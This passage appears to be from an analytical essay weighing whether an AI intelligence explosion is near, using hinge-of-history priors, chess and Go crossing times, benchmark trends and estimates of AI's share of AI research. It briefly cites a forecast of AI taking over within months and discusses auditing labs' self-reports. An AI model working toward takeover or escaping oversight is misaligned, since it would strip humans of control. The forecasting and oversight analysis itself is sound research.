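An 80-century period of fast growth is still long. One reader reaction that Karnofsky describes in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* amounts to "call me in a few thousand years". He replies that he tries to look at history like an observer billions of years old, to whom today's growth has only just begun. But a takeoff in the year 5000 would also be happening "now" to that observer. Even if a takeoff were certain to occur during the period of fast growth, and equally likely in each century, the chance of it occurring in this century would be only 1.25%.

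Raising that figure requires a reason to expect a takeoff early in the period. Karnofsky points out that growth has sped up over thousands of years, and that a curve David Roodman fitted to this history reaches infinity this century. He acknowledges that the curve's shape is disputed. He also considers stagnation and collapse possible, and a century of 2% growth could come before either.

### The most influential time

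The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, thinks this is probably false. He measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He then asks whether we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

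If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. When a clinical trial just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, its result is about three times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

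He also finds the claim "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically unlikely, but if the cards come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if our reasoning implies that we live at the most important time ever, the reasoning is more likely to be faulty. People have made this mistake before. Over two thousand years ago, Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unify the world was the "one moment in ten thousand ages".

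MacAskill accepts that rapid growth is the best argument against his view. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, he says, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000-year period we live in. But that doesn't favour this century over later ones. If the 10% is spread evenly over a hundred centuries, each gets 0.1%. He expects later people to have more influence because they will know more. In the same way, we can do more good than a well-educated European could in 1600, when such a person believed in werewolves and knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival.

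### Which prior to use

In the comments on an earlier version, MacAskill (2019), *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord replied that almost everything depends on the prior, which he thinks should decline over time because some decisive events, such as extinction, can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. He applies Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky also used for failed attempts at an intelligence explosion. *Homo sapiens* has gone about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the chance for the next century is about one in 2,000. Measuring time in human lives instead makes the next century equivalent to about a twentieth of history so far, which raises the chance to 5%. Ord prefers a variant of the rule that gives 2.5%.

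MacAskill objects that this method gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person who ever lived would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if billions were sure to follow. Ord answers that he wouldn't use the method where the total population is known and one person's strength doesn't prevent another's. A commenter illustrates the difference with names. The first year anyone is called Steve is likely to come early in history, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time.

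The first takeoff, like the first Steve, is a first occurrence, so Ord's prior suits it better than MacAskill's. But MacAskill's other objection, that the result depends on when the count starts, is serious. Laplace's rule gives a takeoff in the next decade an 11% chance if we count the roughly seven decades since AI research began in the 1950s, but only 0.005% if we count all 20,000 decades of *Homo sapiens*. Starting with AI research seems more reasonable, because a takeoff was impossible before there were computers, but that choice relies on a view about what causes takeoffs.

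Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that MacAskill changed the question by assuming a vast future. Parfit considered the present critical because humanity might not survive it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that it is the first of a million. The prior probability that this is the most influential century still to come is the average of its chances in the two futures, weighted by their probabilities. This is slightly above 10%, because this century has no competitors if it is the last. Using the expected number of centuries, about 900,000, would wrongly give a prior of about one in 900,000.

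Mogensen also questions the argument from growing knowledge. The argument implies that we have more influence than anyone before us, and MacAskill says that kind of claim deserves a very low prior.

### Unusual, influential, or about to take off

The century from 1870 to 1970 was unusual but did not contain a takeoff. An era can also be influential without unusual growth: MacAskill's candidates for influential eras include the period when today's major religions began, when the world economy was growing very slowly by modern standards. A takeoff could also happen at a time of little influence in his sense, if nobody alive understood how to affect the outcome.

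MacAskill's low prior therefore counts against a takeoff this century only if the takeoff would also determine the rest of history. He attributes the view that it would to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and argues that anyone who finds it incredible that we live at the hinge of history must reject their story of superintelligence. This seems right about the story as a whole, but one could reject its claim that the first superintelligence controls the future and still expect AI to speed up AI research.

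The step from rapid growth to a takeoff is also uncertain. A rich and fast-growing economy can pay for the chips and researchers that a takeoff would need, but the loop gain could still be below one. Alexander's 30% covers any change as large as farming or industry, neither of which involved AI improving AI. If half of such future changes would come through AI, the figure for a takeoff would be about 15%.

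None of these arguments shows how much ability a machine would need to start an intelligence explosion. The threshold could be far above human level and machines could still reach it within a lifetime of matching the human brain, as the earlier example of doubling computing power showed. Rapid growth therefore makes it less surprising that a takeoff would come soon, but it is not evidence that the threshold is just above human ability, so it doesn't affect Walsh's objection to that claim.

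### What would reject this answer

A long return to slow growth would be the clearest evidence against the claim that our unusual era leads to a takeoff. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* reports that long-range projections by economists mostly show growth continuing to decline. A few decades of decline would prove little, since a takeoff could still follow. Two centuries of growth below 0.2% a year, with capable AI cheap and widely used, would be much harder to reconcile with the claim. The years from 1800 to 2100 would then look even more unusual than they do now, but they would have led to stagnation. A slump caused by war or a shrinking population would be weaker evidence, because it might only delay a takeoff.

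Historians could test MacAskill's suspicion about faulty reasoning by picking dates at random and judging how good a case informed people had for thinking their own time decisive. He guesses that in one century out of a hundred, people who weren't at the hinge of history would have had strong-seeming evidence that they were, so such evidence can favour the hinge claim by a factor of at most 100. If historians found a strong case in one century out of five, that maximum would fall to five, and a prior of 1% would rise only to about 5%.

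## Measurements of AI progress and of AI doing AI research

Four of the answers about the takeoff threshold imply different curves of AI progress. The table shows these curves assuming the number of researchers and chips stays constant, because adding either can speed up progress wherever the threshold lies.

| Where the threshold lies | Predicted pace of progress | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
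| At research parity | Moderate gains, then sharp acceleration as automation nears completion | Strong acceleration while people still do much of the work, or none after parity |
| Far above human ability | A steady pace through parity and beyond | Self-sustaining acceleration at or before parity |
| Far below human ability | Acceleration already under way | Little change of pace although AI does much of the research |
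| Nowhere | A smooth curve | A sudden change over a small range of automation |

An observation selection effect or an unusual era could explain why people live near a takeoff. Both explanations are compatible with any shape of the progress curve, so neither predicts a particular pace. If the question is ill posed, different measures of progress should disagree about where the curve bends.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

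Like Good, Yudkowsky expected machines to cross the human range quickly, because he thought the gap between an average person and Einstein was trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Scott Alexander found this convincing at first. In his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he tried to reconcile it with the history of game-playing computers, which suggests that machines cross the human range slowly.

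Chess has the longest record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by Katja Grace, starts in 1957 with a program that had an Elo rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't require a higher rating, and no program's rating passed the human record until Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006. Programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the human record. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558. Programs gained an average of about 43 points a year before passing the human record and about 47 a year afterward, so the rate of progress barely changed. The earlier rate is rough because the 1957 rating comes from a book that gives no source for it.

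AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, from some time before 1987 to 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Progress was much faster near the end. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. AI Impacts (2020) also found that software for recognising the contents of photographs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

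Alexander considers several explanations for the slow crossings of the human range. The brain may play chess as inefficiently as a calculator built from blocks inside a computer game does arithmetic, so that weak players play almost as badly as possible. Computers may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, with an average that falls within the human range. Or the human range may be enormous. In one sample of 46 men, the largest brain exceeded the smallest in size by about as much as the smallest exceeded a chimpanzee's. Alexander doesn't settle on any of these explanations. One of his readers adds a selection effect, which is that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance of winning.

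The wider the range of human ability, the less of a coincidence it would be for the threshold to fall within it. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew by more than seven orders of magnitude over the 49 years in chess. In the earlier illustration, the threshold could lie anywhere in 20 orders of magnitude, so a human range of more than seven would contain it by chance more than a third of the time. It is unknown whether human ability at AI research spans a similarly wide range.

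General-purpose systems now cross such ranges faster. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but says that AI recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

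These crossings are weak evidence about a takeoff threshold, because a chess program produces moves, not better chess programs. Its loop gain is zero at every rating from 800 to 3558, so every answer in the table predicts a curve with no sudden change in slope. AlphaZero comes closer to a loop because it learned by playing against itself, so as it improved, it had better games to learn from. But people had fixed its learning algorithm in advance. AlphaZero's rating in 2017 was just below 3500, and other programs soon reached about the same rating without it.

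### The pace of general progress

The broadest public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. It combines 37 benchmarks into one number, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. The rate has since held nearly steady. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year.

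The bend in April 2024 came too early to be the acceleration expected if the threshold for an intelligence explosion were far below human ability. In January 2025, nine months after the bend, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic accepted into its software. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. If AI's own work had driven the acceleration, the slope should have changed little in 2024 and a lot afterwards, but the opposite happened. New training methods are a likelier cause, since the first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared in 2024.

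Growth in inputs can also explain the index's current slope. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). At that rate, a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which matches Genewein and colleagues' estimate. The part of that growth due to algorithms includes any help researchers already get from AI, but explaining the slope requires no further boost.

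METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, shows a similar acceleration. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, which equals about a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time. Anthropic gives a longer doubling time of about four months.

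METR found a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that completes nearly all the tasks would get much the same result whether its horizon was 20 hours or 60, so the series cannot reliably show a recent acceleration. Other tests have the same weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models master, within months, evaluations that designers expected to stay hard for years.

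Even a perfect benchmark would measure only how capable AI is, not how much AI contributed to that capability compared with people and chips. Anthropic therefore turned to evidence from inside the company.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

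Anthropic drew these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledges that its own models did the rating. A constant error would distort the level more than the trend. But if the models' ratings became more generous over time, or employees began to write more about what Claude did, the figures would overstate the rise.

Anthropic's automation share in the same summer can be over 80%, 26% or zero, depending on whether it counts lines of code written by AI, tasks that AI leads, or tasks that need no human. The choice of measure affects whether automation appears to exceed 1/*r*, the condition for an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by 22 researchers, estimates *r* from the history of three areas of AI research. 董's summary for a Chinese financial news site, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives the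 central estimates as about 1.2 to 1.9, which put the threshold between 53% and 83% automation. Anthropic is near the top of that range or above it by lines of code, and well below it by tasks that AI leads. The condition requires weighting tasks by their importance to progress, which neither count does.

OpenAI's evidence is just as open to interpretation. The 22 researchers cite its September 2026 report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) adds that a person still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Success with occasional help doesn't remove people from the process, as success without help would. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues from OpenAI's data on real research tasks that AI can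 automate only short stretches of the research process, and he sees no clear upward trend on those tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two projects can't establish a success rate, because agents that succeeded half the time would still fail both in a quarter of such tests. The results do fit the idea that judgement will be among the last parts of research to be automated.

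Other evidence suggests that judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with those of its models, Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models. They also find that models beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem but rarely solve complex debugging problems. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw AI as one more software tool. The 2026 figures weaken the second view, but they don't yet establish that full automation is coming.

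### How much AI speeds up AI progress

More automation does not necessarily speed up progress proportionally. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. The system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's September 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. A doubling corresponds to a loop gain of 0.5, so the finding is consistent with any gain below that.

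Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain more directly. If *r* is one and a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the ECI, the loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI had no proven effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, less than the 15% needed.

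The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the economists point out. It comes from a survey and concerns tasks that people do, which are only part of the inputs to research. A METR survey of technical workers gave a figure of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the loop gain for each figure, with *r* at one, as in the economists' calculation, and at 1.9, the top of the range in the 22-author paper.

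| Speed-up over 16 ECI points | Loop gain if *r* is 1 | Loop gain if *r* is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.07 |

Only the most generous combination gives a gain above one. Naam estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures its strength in the same way, its gain is 0.1 to 0.2, which is close to the top left of the table.

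These gains are averages over the whole period since February 2025, but the effect of AI on research has been growing. If the entire fourfold speed-up came during the last eight of those 16 points, each of the eight brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the 15% threshold even with *r* at one. So the current gain per point could be above the threshold even if the average is below it. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the loop is strengthening and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

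The 22-author paper, by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others, considers what would follow full automation. According to 董, it calculates that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half if *r* stays in the range it cites, so that a year's progress would take about five weeks. The toy model from the section on growth gives a similar figure only at the top of that range. Starting from threefold yearly improvement, a tenfold speed-up takes 1.7 years with *r* at 1.9 and 4.9 years with *r* at 1.2. A sudden jump in the research workforce at full automation would shorten both times. The paper acknowledges that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate or diminishing returns could prevent an explosion, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*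 (2026) notes.

The newest evidence, from November 2026, points to a stronger loop than the system card did. METR examined Anthropic's progress using non-public data, including the company's own version of the capabilities index. In the passage Noahpinion quotes, METR says that progress accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. In the newsletter post *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could now be twice that of 2024–2025, and concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement.

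If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times faster. That corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.4, which is still below the crossover. It is also consistent with the system card, since AI alone would not have doubled the pace. The calculation assumes that both figures describe the same increase, and it combines a guess with a second-hand report.

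Forecasters nevertheless reacted strongly to METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes a new timelines update from the AI Futures Project and says that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with AI possibly taking over within six to twelve months. Christiano has long expected smooth progress, and his new forecast illustrates that smooth progress can still be very fast. thezvi asks why forecasts should be so sensitive to a few points on one company's graph, when the laboratories had been describing the same trend for months.

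### Other things that move the curves

Nobody has held the inputs to AI research constant. Staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. METR's finding rules out one other explanation for the change, faster growth in training compute, but more staff, data or compute for experiments could still account for part of it. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so that share must have started at 1% or less. Such a shift could produce a burst of progress that ends once the share stops growing.

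A burst of progress can also come from improvement in one part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, which AI might improve quickly, but only by a factor of two. If AI helps mostly with problems that have easily checked answers, progress can accelerate until those gains run out, and the acceleration will look like a takeoff for a while. They also consider it plausible that AI will accelerate progress on optimization benchmarks without accelerating the broader work the economy needs.

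Higher spending complicates the comparison further. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Noahpinion summarises, find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Cost per unit is a better guide to this than speed alone, but it also reflects falling chip prices, rising salaries and rising ambition.

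Some evidence against an acceleration is flawed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) plots AI progress from 2012 to 2025 as a line with no inflection point and takes this as evidence that no self-improvement has begun. But the line was calculated from the growth of training compute and a formula that converts compute into performance, so it could bend only if compute growth did. The paper also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose about fivefold. But gains on a test with a maximum of 100% must shrink as scores approach the maximum, whatever happens to the underlying ability.

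Most of the internal evidence comes from companies with a stake in what it shows. They may overstate AI's contribution to impress investors or understate it to reassure regulators, and outsiders can rarely check. Anthropic's models had mastered the tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its February 2026 risk report. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The 22 researchers would address this by placing auditors inside the companies and requiring the companies to report the share of research that is automated, the pace of progress and the division of research spending.

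Training pauses bias measurements in the opposite direction from most of these confounders, because they lower the measured pace without weakening the loop. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, and in September the Associated Press reported another pause, of its latest models. Pauses also widen the gap between what a company has built and what the public can test, so a flat stretch in a public index during these months would be poor evidence that the loop had weakened.

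### Which predictions the data weaken

The evidence counts most against the view that an intelligence explosion can begin far below human-level ability. AI went from writing a few per cent of one leading company's code to writing most of it, while the public index kept rising at about the same rate. Most estimates of the loop gain are below one. A weak form of the view is still possible, because a gain barely above one would produce growth too slow to notice for years, and the acceleration that METR reports at Anthropic could be the start of a larger one.

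The central prediction of the far-above answer is that AI progress will keep a steady pace after AI reaches parity with humans. No measurement can test this yet because no system has reached parity. The reported effect on research productivity has risen with each new model, which is some evidence against the prediction. The evidence would be stronger if the rise continued in a controlled comparison, because the reported speed-ups come from different surveys of different people.

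It is still hard to tell a kink at research parity from a smooth curve with no threshold. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026. Suppose these agents can do ten times as much work as its researchers, and that the automation share is 26%, the share of tasks that Claude leads. If AI labour can freely replace human labour, research effort should be 1.8 times what people would achieve alone. If every task is a bottleneck for the rest, it should be 1.3 times. The rough estimate of 1.7 above is closer to the first figure, but its uncertainty is much larger than the gap between the two. At an automation share of 50%, the two predictions would be 3.2 and 1.8.
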